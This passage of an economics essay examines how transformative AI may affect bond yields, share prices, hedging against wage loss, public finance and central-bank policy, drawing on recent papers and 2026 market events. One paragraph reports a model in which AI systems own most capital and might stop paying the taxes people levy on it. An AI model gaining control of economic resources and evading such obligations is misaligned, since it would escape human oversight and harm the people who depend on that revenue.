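The sample has only 30 dates, and the windows overlap heavily because 16 of them fall in 2025. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse affected bonds for reasons unrelated to AI. Dropping any single release leaves the results similar, but dropping certain pairs or groups of three makes them statistically insignificant.

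The effects also seem too large to be permanent. Between October 2023 and early December 2025, the companies released models on 25 of the dates. If each release had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 points, the ten-year real yield would have fallen by 2.5 points, but it fell by 0.64. Either most of the effect wore off, or other news pushed yields back up.

### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

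In the simple theory, a lower real yield means that investors expect less growth, more uncertainty or a smaller risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi find little role for uncertainty. With γ at 2, to explain the fall in yields, the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the annual chance of either extinction or abundance so great that money stops mattering by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points less annual growth or a 2.9-point lower annual chance of those outcomes. It would be odd for investors to become so much more pessimistic about growth each time AI improved faster than expected, and Andrews and Farboodi call the numbers surprisingly large.

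They discuss several alternatives that allow expected growth to rise while yields fall:

- **Who gains:** AI may enrich shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds become poorer, so bond buyers save more.
- **A flood of savings:** AI may enrich people who already save most of their income, and some of that money goes into bonds.
- **Safer government debt:** Faster growth would bring in more tax, so investors may worry less about lending to the government.

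Some evidence counts against the last explanation. If investors had come to see American debt as safer, the price of insuring it against default should have fallen, but that price showed no strong pattern around the releases. The first two explanations would be more convincing if share prices had jumped, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did around random dates. Share prices vary so much, though, that a real effect could be hard to detect.

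None of these theories readily explains why yields didn't rise after the disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't bad news overall. Metaculus users' estimate of the chance of human-level AI before 2040 still rose around those releases, by an average of half a percentage point.

By contrast, long-term yields rose around the releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as Björkegren reports in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Investors may have expected the gains from open models to be shared widely and the gains from closed ones to go mainly to shareholders, but the data don't show that this was the reason.

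Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that the data can't determine which explanation is right. Their evidence that AI news affects bonds is stronger than their evidence on whether investors expect faster or slower growth.

### Who owns the gains

Two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca show how much depends on who will own the AI. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI takes over all human labour at an uncertain date, and its owners receive the income that workers used to earn. Households receive shares of the AI workforce in proportion to the capital they own on that day. They therefore cut consumption to build up capital beforehand, but the AI workforce has a fixed size, so when they all do this, none of them gets a larger share.

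Interest rates rise in the model even though so much saving lowers the productive return on capital. Capital comes with a claim on future AI labour and a bond does not, so a bond has to pay much more to attract buyers. One-year real rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent if every household receives the same amount of AI labour. The model takes its dates for AI's arrival from Metaculus and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and productivity grows by 30 per cent a year after AI arrives.

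Actual short-term rates are far from that level. Two-year government bonds yielded 4.79 per cent in early December, before subtracting inflation. Maresca notes that most households probably don't share the forecasters' views about AI. They also may not expect their wealth on one particular day to determine their income afterwards.

In the second paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the safe interest rate instead falls to near zero as growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year. The extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets rises from 6 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

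The difference comes from who buys the bonds. In the 2025 model, anyone can buy capital and share in the gains, so bonds must offer a competitive return. In the 2026 model, as Andrews and Farboodi explain, the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may own little of the risky capital that benefits from AI. If AI also makes their work less valuable, they expect to become poorer while the economy booms, so they buy more bonds to protect themselves.

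The Ramsey rule still applies, but g has to be the growth of the bond buyers' own consumption. If ρ is 1 per cent and γ is 1, the real rate is 12 per cent when bond buyers expect their consumption to grow by 11 per cent a year, along with the economy. The rate is zero when they expect their consumption to fall by 1 per cent a year, however rich the shareholders become.

Share ownership in the United States is unequal enough for many people to miss out on a boom, but the poorest half of households, who own hardly any shares, don't own many government bonds either. Wealthy families and pension funds typically hold both. If they expected their shares to make them much richer, they would want fewer bonds at today's prices, and yields would rise. Extra returns of 20 per cent would also tempt people to borrow cheaply and buy shares, unless the risk was too great or nobody would lend to them. Maresca's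 second model shows that low yields can accompany rapid growth, but not that American bond yields would stay low in a boom.

Even widely shared growth might leave interest rates low if an extra dollar remained as useful to people as they got richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point, citing work in which a steady supply of new products keeps extra spending worthwhile. Turner's example is an imaginary drug that gives people a hundred more years of healthy life. Someone who expected to be able to buy it would have good reason to save for the drug and for the extra years. Rates might also hardly change if people cared only about how their income compared with everyone else's. In both cases, a risk of extinction would still raise rates.

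A ten-year real yield of 2.9 per cent is therefore evidence against only one fairly specific belief, that explosive growth will almost certainly arrive within a decade and make bond buyers much richer. If investors believed that, the yield should be several times as high. The actual yield is compatible with a 10 per cent chance of such growth, with a boom that mostly benefits other people, and with investors who have given the matter little thought. A much higher yield would be ambiguous too, because heavier government borrowing, more spending on data centres or a greater fear of extinction could also cause it.

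## How can investors choose what to hold without a precedent?

Even an investor who was certain that AI would make the economy grow much faster would not know what to own. Faster growth does not necessarily make shares more valuable, even if companies' profits grow as fast as the economy.

### Why faster growth can lower share prices

A share is worth the dividends it will pay, discounted at the return r that investors require. If dividends grow at a steady rate g, the discounted payments add up to:

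price / dividend = 1 / (r − g)

A rise in g alone would raise the price. But people who expect to be richer also require a higher return, r = ρ + γg, where ρ is impatience and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Combining the two equations gives:

price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + (γ − 1) × g)

If γ is 1, the two effects cancel. Faster growth lowers the ratio if γ is above 1 and raises it if γ is below 1. The table assumes that ρ is 3 per cent and ignores risk.

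| Growth per year | Price/dividend if γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 33 | 20 |
| 5% | 200 | 33 | 12.5 |
| 10% | No finite price | 33 | 7.7 |

If a share pays a dividend of $1 and investors have a γ of 2, its price falls at once from $20 to $12.50 when they learn that growth will be 5 per cent instead of 2. The share then returns 13 per cent a year instead of 7, so an existing holder who reinvests the dividends will, after about nine years, have as much as if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. Most of the range that economists usually assume for γ is above 1, which implies a lower ratio of price to dividend when growth rises.

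### Who gets the profits?

The formula also assumes that the dividends of companies people already own keep pace with the economy, but they may not. If several AI companies sell nearly the same service, competition forces prices down and customers get most of the benefit.

New companies may also take business from old ones. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) calls this displacement risk. In its model, innovation makes the whole economy more productive but reduces the profits of existing firms and the value of older workers' skills. Much of the gain goes to future inventors through companies they have yet to found, so investors can't buy shares in those companies today.

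Suppose the economy grows by 5 per cent a year, but competition from new companies limits dividend growth at existing ones to 2 per cent. With ρ at 3 per cent and γ at 1, investors whose consumption grows as fast as the economy require a return of 8 per cent, and the price/dividend ratio falls from 33 to 17. If their consumption also grows by only 2 per cent, they require a return of 5 per cent and the ratio stays at 33. Share prices then look healthy even though shareholders' consumption is growing much more slowly than the economy.

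*Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) reports that new firms account for a significant part of the growth in the stock market's total value, and that these gains go to a small share of the population. Anthropic is a recent example. Soon after its shares began trading publicly in November 2026, the company was worth about $1.06 trillion, according to a headline carried by 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体股跌幅扩大* (2026). Most of that value had built up while ordinary investors could buy into Anthropic only indirectly, if at all.

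### Railways and the internet

Investors who correctly predicted the success of earlier technologies often lost money on them. American railways grew from about 9,000 miles of line in 1850 to more than 30,000 in 1860. Yet *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) reports that railway shares fell by 58 per cent between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell by 34 per cent. These figures exclude dividends, and the railway index covered only about 25 companies in 1850.

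The internet boom followed a similar course. The NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000. It was back at its 1996 level by October 2002, and anyone who bought at the peak had by then lost about three quarters of their money. American productivity growth then rose from about 1 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2004, so the crash came before much of the economic benefit.

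Pástor and Veronesi argue that rational investors could produce this pattern. While a technology is used on a small scale, its failure would hurt only the people who invested in it, and they can spread that risk by owning other assets. Once the whole economy seems likely to adopt the technology, its success or failure affects everyone's wealth. Investors then demand a higher return for holding shares in it, which lowers the share price even though the technology is succeeding. The pattern is also partly an effect of hindsight, because historians study the technologies that succeeded, and investors at the time didn't know which ones would.

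Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, doubt this explanation. Under the original paper's main assumptions, prices rise and then crash only if the economy must make an all-or-nothing decision about the technology on a date fixed in advance. If firms can adopt it whenever they like, risk increases gradually and prices keep rising. The theory also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving, but internet companies' profits fell sharply during the crash. Whether or not the theory is right, people who held the shares through the crashes lost money when prices fell.

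### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Gutierrez and Ready found that the prices and profits of AI companies rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. Prices continued to rise for much of 2026, and the Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October. Chip shares then fell by more than 10 per cent in both October and November, their first consecutive monthly falls of that size since 2008, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Together, the two falls amount to a loss of more than 19 per cent.

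Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the worst day was 5 November, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 4.4 per cent after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes other worries about the cost of borrowing and the return on AI spending. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned for 2028 at risk. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, had lost at least half their value in a month.

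Shares fell again on 4 December. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, almost unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). An index of chip companies lost 6.4 per cent that day, but Anthropic's shares rose more than 4 per cent to a record, according to 每日经济新闻.

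A shareholder could be right that AI would keep improving and still lose money because a rival won the customers, voters blocked construction, or the share price already reflected expectations of even faster growth. The date of purchase also mattered. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) reports that the chip index was still 35.9 per cent higher on 2 December than at the start of the year, so someone who bought the shares in January had made money, even though someone who bought them in early October had lost it.

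### Insurance against losing one's wages

People also buy some assets for protection. Homeowners lose money on insurance on average, but it pays out when they need money most. An asset that gains value when AI destroys people's wages could be worth owning for the same reason.

Suppose a worker faces a 10 per cent chance that AI will halve their income. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to them if that happens. A contract that pays $1 only in that case pays 10 cents on average, yet the worker would benefit from buying it at any price up to 40 cents. For the founder of an AI company, who would become twice as rich in that case, the contract is worth only 2.5 cents. An engineer paid partly in AI shares faces the opposite danger, since they could lose both their job and the value of their shares if the boom failed.

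Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, applies this idea to the stock market. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, first circulated the argument in 2025 as *Hedging the AI Singularity*. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but also halves the share that goes to a typical household, whose consumption therefore falls by a quarter. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 per cent. With γ at 4, the model gives these price/dividend ratios:

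| Chance of the leap each year | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a one-in-five risk that it causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In the model, if the leap has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, AI shares are twice as expensive relative to their dividends as other shares. Most of that gap exists because investors want insurance against the leap. If the leap left households' consumption unchanged, AI shares would be only about 1.2 times as expensive. A risk of human extinction narrows the gap because investors would not be alive to benefit from their shares.

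Listed AI shares offer households limited protection because households can't buy the private and future companies that gain most. With access to those companies, households could insure themselves fully, and most of the extra demand for listed AI shares would disappear. The protection also depends on how much someone holds. When the chance of a leap is 1 per cent a year, the leap raises the price of AI shares about 2.4-fold. Someone with $10,000 of them would gain $14,000, less than the $15,000 lost in one year from a 25 per cent cut to a $60,000 salary.

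In a more extreme case, output rises tenfold but household consumption halves, and the model gives no finite price for AI shares. This is a sign that the equations no longer describe a real market, since nobody can pay more than they have. The model also assumes that AI companies' dividends will rise when wages collapse, but if cheap, freely available AI replaced the workers, both wages and AI companies' profits could fall.

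AI agents wrote almost all of the paper from Chen's outline, as an experiment in automated research. Chen warns in the preface that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI, is incorrect as written. The share-price results do not depend on that proposition.

### Land, energy, chips, shares and bonds

No asset has been through explosive growth, so the table below is based on reasoning from the models, not on past returns. In the table, modest growth means about 3 per cent a year, fast growth 10 per cent and explosive growth 30 per cent.

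| Asset | Modest growth | Fast growth | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Rents rise slowly | Rents rise faster, but so may interest rates | Large gains if land becomes scarce and owners keep the rent |
| Energy companies | Losses if data centres need less power than expected | High profits while power is short | New supply may end the shortage |
| Chip companies | Losses if customers have overbuilt | High sales, with more competitors | Enormous output, but perhaps little profit on each chip |
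| Broad share funds | Returns much like those of the past | Gains if existing companies keep their profits | Depends on how much goes to new and private companies |
| Long-term bonds | Pay about what buyers expect | Large losses if real rates rise | Nearly worthless if real rates rise with growth |

Land is the hardest of these to produce, but people have built on only a small part of it. Land in an office district could lose value if AI did the office work. The formula for valuing shares also applies to land, with rent in place of dividends, so a higher required return can cancel the benefit of faster-growing rents.

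Machines can build power stations and chip factories, so high profits in those industries attract new supply. An industry can also produce vastly more while its share of national income falls, as happened with computers. Energy shares may also give little protection against a failed AI boom. On 5 November, shares in GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, fell by about 6 per cent, and shares in the power company Constellation Energy by 3 per cent.

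A broad fund owns many possible winners but also the companies they displace, and it can buy a private company only after the early gains. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2022) finds that more disruption makes existing listed shares riskier.

Long-term bonds are very sensitive to the real interest rate. If the real rate rises from 3 to 6 per cent, an inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment in thirty years loses 58 per cent of its value. If the rate rises to 11 per cent, the bond loses 89 per cent. A one-year bond would lose only 7 per cent in the second case, and its owner could soon reinvest at the higher rate. But rates might not rise at all. Maresca's two models put them anywhere from near zero to 16 per cent, and Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical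 possibilities".

Long-term bonds could also gain if the boom failed and interest rates fell. On 4 December the ten-year yield fell from 5.08 to 5.02 per cent as investors looked for safety. That raised the price of a ten-year bond by about half a per cent, while the S&P 500 lost 1.5 per cent.

### When a fortune is worth less than it seems

A small chance of an enormous gain can account for most of an investment's average return. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of explosive growth, which would turn $1 of AI shares into $20. That outcome alone adds $2 to the average payoff, so the shares look attractive even if they would become worthless in every other case.

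But a government facing mass unemployment might tax 80 per cent of the gain, which would leave $4.80. If courts or companies honoured the owner's claim only half the time, the average would be $2.40. If the owner had become ten times as rich in other ways, each dollar would be worth only a tenth as much to them when γ is 1. With a 10 per cent chance of explosive growth, these adjustments reduce the original $2 to 2.4 cents. The figure would be 24 cents for someone whose other income had not changed, and higher for someone who had lost their wages.

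These deductions are guesses, but they all apply in the scenario where the shares appear to pay most. They also affect bets on fast growth, such as MacAskill's at four-to-one odds. In Chen's model, transfers from AI owners to households lower the price of AI shares, because households then need less insurance.

### Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Nobody can calculate the probability of explosive growth from past cases, but an investor can test how much a choice depends on that probability. In the next table, after ten years, AI shares are worth 0.3 times their starting value if the boom fails, 1.5 times if growth is modest and 10 times if it is explosive. A broad fund is worth 0.7, 1.6 and 3 times its starting value in the same three cases, and safe bonds are worth 1.3 times theirs in every case. These numbers are invented to show the method, and they ignore taxes and the other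 deductions above.

| What an investor does with $100 | Boom fails | Modest growth | Explosive growth | Average, 2% chance of explosive growth | Average, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows another $100 and buys AI shares | $0 | $170 | $1,870 | $136 | $289 |
| Buys only AI shares | $30 | $150 | $1,000 | $119 | $199 |
| Buys only safe bonds | $130 | $130 | $130 | $130 | $130 |
| Buys 20% AI shares, 40% broad fund, 40% safe bonds | $86 | $146 | $372 | $127 | $151 |

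The first average also assumes a 40 per cent chance that the boom fails, and the second a 30 per cent chance. Buying only AI shares does worse on average than buying safe bonds under the first set of probabilities and much better under the second. So an investor who can't say whether the chance of explosive growth is 2 or 10 per cent can't rank those two choices by their averages. The mixture isn't the best choice in any scenario, but it gains a good deal from explosive growth and loses only 14 per cent if the boom fails.

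Borrowing to buy AI shares has the highest average outcome under both sets of probabilities, but it also has a 30 to 40 per cent chance of losing everything. The average doesn't reflect how much that loss would hurt a household living on its savings. Losing everything would be far worse for the household than missing a large gain, and would leave it with nothing to invest when the outlook becomes clearer.

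The table understates the danger of borrowing because it shows only the value after ten years. CoreWeave and Nebius shares lost at least half their value within a month. An investor who had borrowed half the purchase price would have had nothing left, and the lender could have sold the shares before any recovery. A pension fund can face a similar problem without borrowing, because it may have to sell at low prices to pay each month's pensions.

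## How can governments prepare without knowing which path will come?

A government that can't tell whether AI will bring a boom has fewer ways to spread its risk than an investor, who can hold a mixture of assets. The government's tax revenue, debt payments and citizens' jobs all depend on the same economy. It also can't wait for a clear answer, because a new tax or benefit system can take years to build.

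The usual alternative to betting on one forecast is scenario planning, in which a government describes several paths the economy might take and checks how each policy would perform on each. People who disagree about how likely each path is can still agree on a policy that works tolerably well on all of them. Anton Korinek recommended this approach for AI in a 2023 article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. His three scenarios were business as usual and the two AGI paths that also appear in his paper with Suh.

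The Federal Reserve has begun to do something similar. In November its chair, Kevin Warsh, described several possible paths, which he called illustrative (Inquisitr, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*). On the best path, AI raises growth for a long time and most people benefit. On a worse one, growth is high but many people lose their jobs. Warsh also warned that returns on AI investment could disappoint, causing share prices to fall and unemployment to rise (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Unemployment rises on both bad paths, so a better system of unemployment benefits would help on either.

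### Act now, or prepare to act

A measure that would help on every path is worth adopting now. If a measure would help on some paths but be wasteful or harmful on others, a government can write the law and build the payment system in advance, then start the programme only when an agreed indicator reaches a set level.

Anthropic (2026) organised its June economic policy framework in much this way, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger. The company would gain or lose from many of the policies it discusses.

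| Unemployment | Examples of what Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all adults, easier entry to licensed occupations, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, help for people whose benefits have run out |
| Above past peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, more public spending on work such as care and teaching |

Anthropic wants the accounts to start early because investments take time to grow. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 after twenty years but only $1,280 after five. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would therefore do little for someone who lost their job in 2028.

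Other early measures have a mixed record. Wage insurance temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take one that pays less. American evidence suggests that it gets people back to work and can pay for itself, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Some measures could become harmful if conditions changed. A tax credit for firms that keep their workers makes sense if the jobs will soon be useful again, but otherwise it ties people's incomes to jobs that are no longer useful.

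If unemployment reached about 10 per cent, Anthropic would also support rules to slow the replacement of workers, as long as they applied to every firm. It lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use in case unemployment rises above past peaks, but it doesn't yet recommend any of them. The framework is therefore most specific about measures that would cost AI companies little.

The choice of trigger matters. In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario for 2030, unemployment is only 4.6 per cent, too low to trigger any of the stronger measures. Yet labour's share of income would fall from 60 per cent to about 56, based on the scenario's figures for pay and employment. Anthropic suggests that governments monitor the labour share but does not suggest using it as a trigger.

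### A payment that starts when labour's share falls

Suppose a law gives every adult an equal payment whenever labour's share of income is below 50 per cent. The total is half of the shortfall multiplied by the country's output:

total payment = ½ × (50% − labour's share) × output

In the institute's extreme scenario, labour's share falls to about 45 per cent. In a country with output of $30 trillion and 270 million adults, the programme would then pay out $750 billion a year, or about $2,800 per adult. If labour's share fell to 5 per cent and output doubled, each adult would receive $50,000 a year. The programme would cost nothing if labour's share never fell below 50 per cent, so people who expect little from AI have less reason to oppose it.

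But $2,800 is a poor substitute for a lost salary, so the country would still need unemployment benefits. The labour share can also give the wrong signal. In a recession, profits often fall faster than wages, so labour's share can rise while millions lose their jobs. If AI stocks collapsed and caused a recession, the payment might not start. In a boom, labour's share can fall while wages rise, and the payment would then go to people who were already getting richer. A sensible law would combine the labour share with other indicators, such as unemployment and typical pay.

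The law would also have to name one statistical series for labour's share, because measures differ. The share today is 60 per cent in Korinek and colleagues' model, but 53 per cent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for businesses outside farming. Under the payment rule above, an error of one percentage point would change total payments by $150 billion a year. Averaging the figures over a year would smooth out some errors but delay the start of payments. At $750 billion a year, starting one quarter late would leave about $188 billion unpaid.

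Better data are therefore worth paying for even before anyone knows whether the programme will be needed. Anthropic proposes more money for statistical agencies, a small government unit to track AI's effects, and a requirement that AI companies and other firms report how they use AI and what happens to their workers. The systems that deliver benefits also need attention. During the pandemic, American states took months to pay extended unemployment benefits, partly because their computer systems were outdated.

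### Taxes when less income comes from work

These payments would come due just as the usual source of tax revenue was shrinking. Advanced economies rely heavily on taxing wages, and Anthropic notes that effective tax rates on labour are well above those on capital. Suppose a country taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. If labour's share of income falls from 60 to 30 per cent, revenue falls from 24 to 19.5 per cent of output. But if output also doubles, the government collects 63 per cent more in real terms than before. A falling labour share therefore causes a shortage of revenue mainly if output grows slowly or if spending has to keep up with output.

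Raising taxes on wages would not solve the problem for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that such a tax could raise. If people work less when taxes rise, maximum revenue as a share of output is:

s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to their take-home pay. The table assumes ε is 0.5.

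| Labour's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

American governments collect about 25 per cent of output in taxes. If labour's share of output halved, a tax on wages alone would need a rate of about 87 per cent to raise that much.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first, for example through a value-added tax. Someone with $150 to spend can buy $100 of goods under a 50 per cent sales tax. They could buy the same amount if the government instead took a third of their wages and existing wealth. A constant consumption tax therefore falls on owners of capital as well as workers, and it taxes spending at the same rate whether it happens now or in thirty years.

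A tax on the returns to capital falls more heavily on people who wait longer to spend their savings. At a return of 10 per cent a year, $1 grows to $17.40 in thirty years. If the government takes half of each year's return, the same $1 grows to only $4.30, 75 per cent less. A loss that large would discourage people from investing in the machines that make the economy grow.

But an owner who saves nearly everything pays little consumption tax for decades. High consumption taxes also encourage people to evade them and to do unpaid work at home instead of buying things, for example by washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, the best consumption tax is almost infinite, which would make everyone's consumption equal. No government could collect such a tax, and when Korinek and Lockwood limit the rate, some tax on capital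 income becomes worthwhile despite its effect on investment.

Growiec and colleagues expect most income eventually to go to the owners of physical equipment such as chips and robots, so they favour taxing capital to fund a basic income, or giving everyone a share of the capital itself. People would not be allowed to sell these shares, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. A basic income would need to rise with the income from capital, or it would soon become trivial as the economy grew.

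| Tax | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Does not penalise saving | Reaches people who save most of their income only slowly |
| Income from capital | Reaches owners even if they don't spend | Discourages investment, and owners can move capital abroad |
| Computing hardware | Reaches a major source of AI income | Makes AI more expensive for research and industry |
| AI services sold to consumers | Can use existing sales-tax systems | Raises little if the services become very cheap |
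| Land and monopoly profits | Need not discourage investment | Hard to tell monopoly profits from a reward for risk |

Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI that people consume, such as a household's chatbot subscription or robot cleaner, but not, at first, AI that businesses use to produce something else, such as the computing power a company uses to design medicines. Growiec and colleagues warn that a "token tax", which charges for the text and images AI generates, would eventually raise little because most of the income would go to scarce hardware, not software.

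Governments could also own part of the AI industry through a public investment fund. The fund would offer some insurance against losing tax revenue, just as AI shares might insure a worker against losing wages. Korinek and Lockwood write that returns would be modest if AI stalled, but the fall in AI shares this autumn showed that returns could also be negative. A country that borrowed to buy shares could lose money on them at the same time as a recession cut its tax revenue.

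Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AI systems own the capital and use much of it for their own purposes. A consumption tax would raise little from them, so people would need to tax the capital directly. In the simplest version of the model, people should take about 4 per cent of the capital each year, the rate at which they are assumed to discount the future. The tax rate rises to about 11 per cent under assumptions that make people less willing to wait for larger gains. The calculation depends on AI systems continuing to pay the tax, and a government could hardly count on that if they controlled most of the economy.

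Korinek had an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council when the paper appeared, but Anthropic had no input into it. The case for shifting taxes towards consumption while people still own and spend most income rests on standard theory. Weinzierl (2025) adds in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that governments have changed their tax systems after earlier major economic shifts, sometimes late. For example, modern income tax arrived in the early twentieth century, and value-added tax spread in the late twentieth.

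### Does fast growth pay off public debt?

Faster growth makes a given debt smaller relative to the economy, but higher interest rates make the debt itself grow faster. If d is debt as a share of output, r is the real interest rate the government pays and g is growth, then:

next year's d = d × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + deficit before interest

The table starts with debt equal to 100 per cent of output. Thirty-year American government bonds paid a real interest rate of 2.75 per cent in March 2026.

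| Growth | Real interest rate | Debt after 10 years, balanced budget before interest | Debt after 10 years, deficit of 3% before interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.75% | 108% | 139% |
| 5% | 2.75% | 81% | 108% |
| 5% | 8% | 133% | 167% |
| 10% | 5% | 63% | 87% |
| 10% | 11% | 109% | 141% |

Growth of 10 per cent with interest at 11 per cent leaves the debt burden almost the same as growth of 2 per cent with interest at 2.75 per cent. If the Ramsey rule holds with γ at 1, real rates rise as much as growth does, so a boom by itself doesn't reduce the burden of new debt. A boom helps only if rates rise less than growth, as they would if bond buyers expected to miss out on it.

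Borrowing for longer at a fixed rate gives a government some protection against a rise in interest rates. A government that has already borrowed for thirty years keeps paying the same rate even if the market rate rises to 11 per cent, while its tax base grows and bondholders bear the loss. Short-term debt doesn't offer this protection, because the government soon has to replace it at the new rate. But longer borrowing costs more if the boom never comes and rates fall.

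Tax revenue could still determine the outcome. In the earlier example, halving labour's share cut revenue by 4.5 per cent of output. If spending kept pace with output, that loss alone would turn a balanced budget into a larger deficit than any in the table. A finance ministry that counts on growth to pay its debts therefore also assumes that interest rates will stay low and that it will find a way to tax the new income.

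### Central banks in a productivity boom

Central banks face similar uncertainty about interest rates. Higher productivity lowers firms' costs, which should lower inflation. But people who expect to be richer spend more now, and firms borrow to invest, both of which raise inflation.

*How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026) distinguishes between temporary and lasting productivity gains. After a temporary gain, the effect of lower costs tends to outweigh the effect of higher demand, so inflation falls and the central bank may be able to cut rates. A lasting rise in productivity growth makes people expect much higher incomes, so demand may rise faster than supply. It also raises the neutral interest rate, the real rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates the economy nor slows it.

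If the neutral rate rises from 3 to 6 per cent and the inflation target is 2 per cent, the central bank's own rate should be around 8 per cent. A bank that kept its rate at 5 per cent because it still believed the neutral rate was 3 would be stimulating an economy that was already booming. Rugaber reports that Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair, said in November that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates, even if inflation fell. But Warsh has argued that AI could let the economy grow without worsening inflation, which might allow lower rates.

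So far, the extra demand is easier to see than the extra supply. Many of Warsh's colleagues blame data-centre construction for rising prices, and smartphone prices rose at a record pace in October. Musalem, who heads the St. Louis Fed, cited a staff estimate of only a 25 per cent chance that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026. He would keep fighting inflation and cut rates later if the productivity gains arrived.

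He cites two precedents. In the 1970s the Federal Reserve overestimated productivity growth and let inflation take hold. In the 1990s it recognised a real improvement and didn't raise rates, but it kept them above 5 per cent while inflation fell towards 2 per cent. These precedents support caution about promised productivity gains, but they are less useful for an economy growing at 10 per cent, where waiting a year for clearer data could leave interest rates several points too low.

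AI could also push the neutral rate down. In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) weighed the demand for investment, which raises the rate, against the extra saving of workers who fear for their jobs, which lowers it. *Macroeconomic policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) studies the kind of slump Imas described, caused by the loss of workers' spending. Lower interest rates could turn the slump into a boom, but a central bank can't cut them far below zero. Korinek thinks government spending and taxes are the better tool when job losses are concentrated in a few industries.

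A central bank's choice of target matters more when productivity grows fast. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin argues against holding inflation steady. If one of a town's 100 firms learns to produce more cheaply and the central bank keeps average prices stable, that firm has to cut its price and the other 99 have to raise theirs. Every change takes time and money, so it would be cheaper if only the first firm changed its price. Average prices would then fall as output rose.

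Halperin therefore prefers to stabilise nominal GDP (the value of output at current prices) or nominal wages. If the target is 4 per cent growth in nominal GDP, inflation is about 2 per cent when real growth is 2 per cent, but prices fall by about 5.5 per cent a year when real growth is 10 per cent. Falling prices spread some of the gains from growth to anyone with a steady income, including pensioners.

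In Halperin's simplest case, a target for nominal GDP has the same effect as one for wages, but their effects differ if labour's share of income collapses. If nominal GDP grew by 4 per cent a year for ten years while labour's share fell from 60 to 30 per cent, total wages in dollars would fall by 26 per cent, which would make it hard for workers to repay mortgages and other fixed debts. Keeping total wages constant would require nominal GDP to double over the decade, which is growth of about 7 per cent a year.

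Falling prices could also leave a central bank unable to cut rates enough. If the neutral real rate were 11 per cent and prices fell by 5.5 per cent a year, the right nominal rate would be about 5 per cent. If the neutral real rate were close to zero despite fast growth, as in Maresca's second model, the right nominal rate would be about −5.5 per cent, which no central bank could set while people could hold cash. A nominal GDP target would therefore work much better in a boom with a high neutral rate. Halperin himself argues that monetary policy can avoid making a transition worse but can't determine who gains from it.

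### How much danger is faster growth worth?

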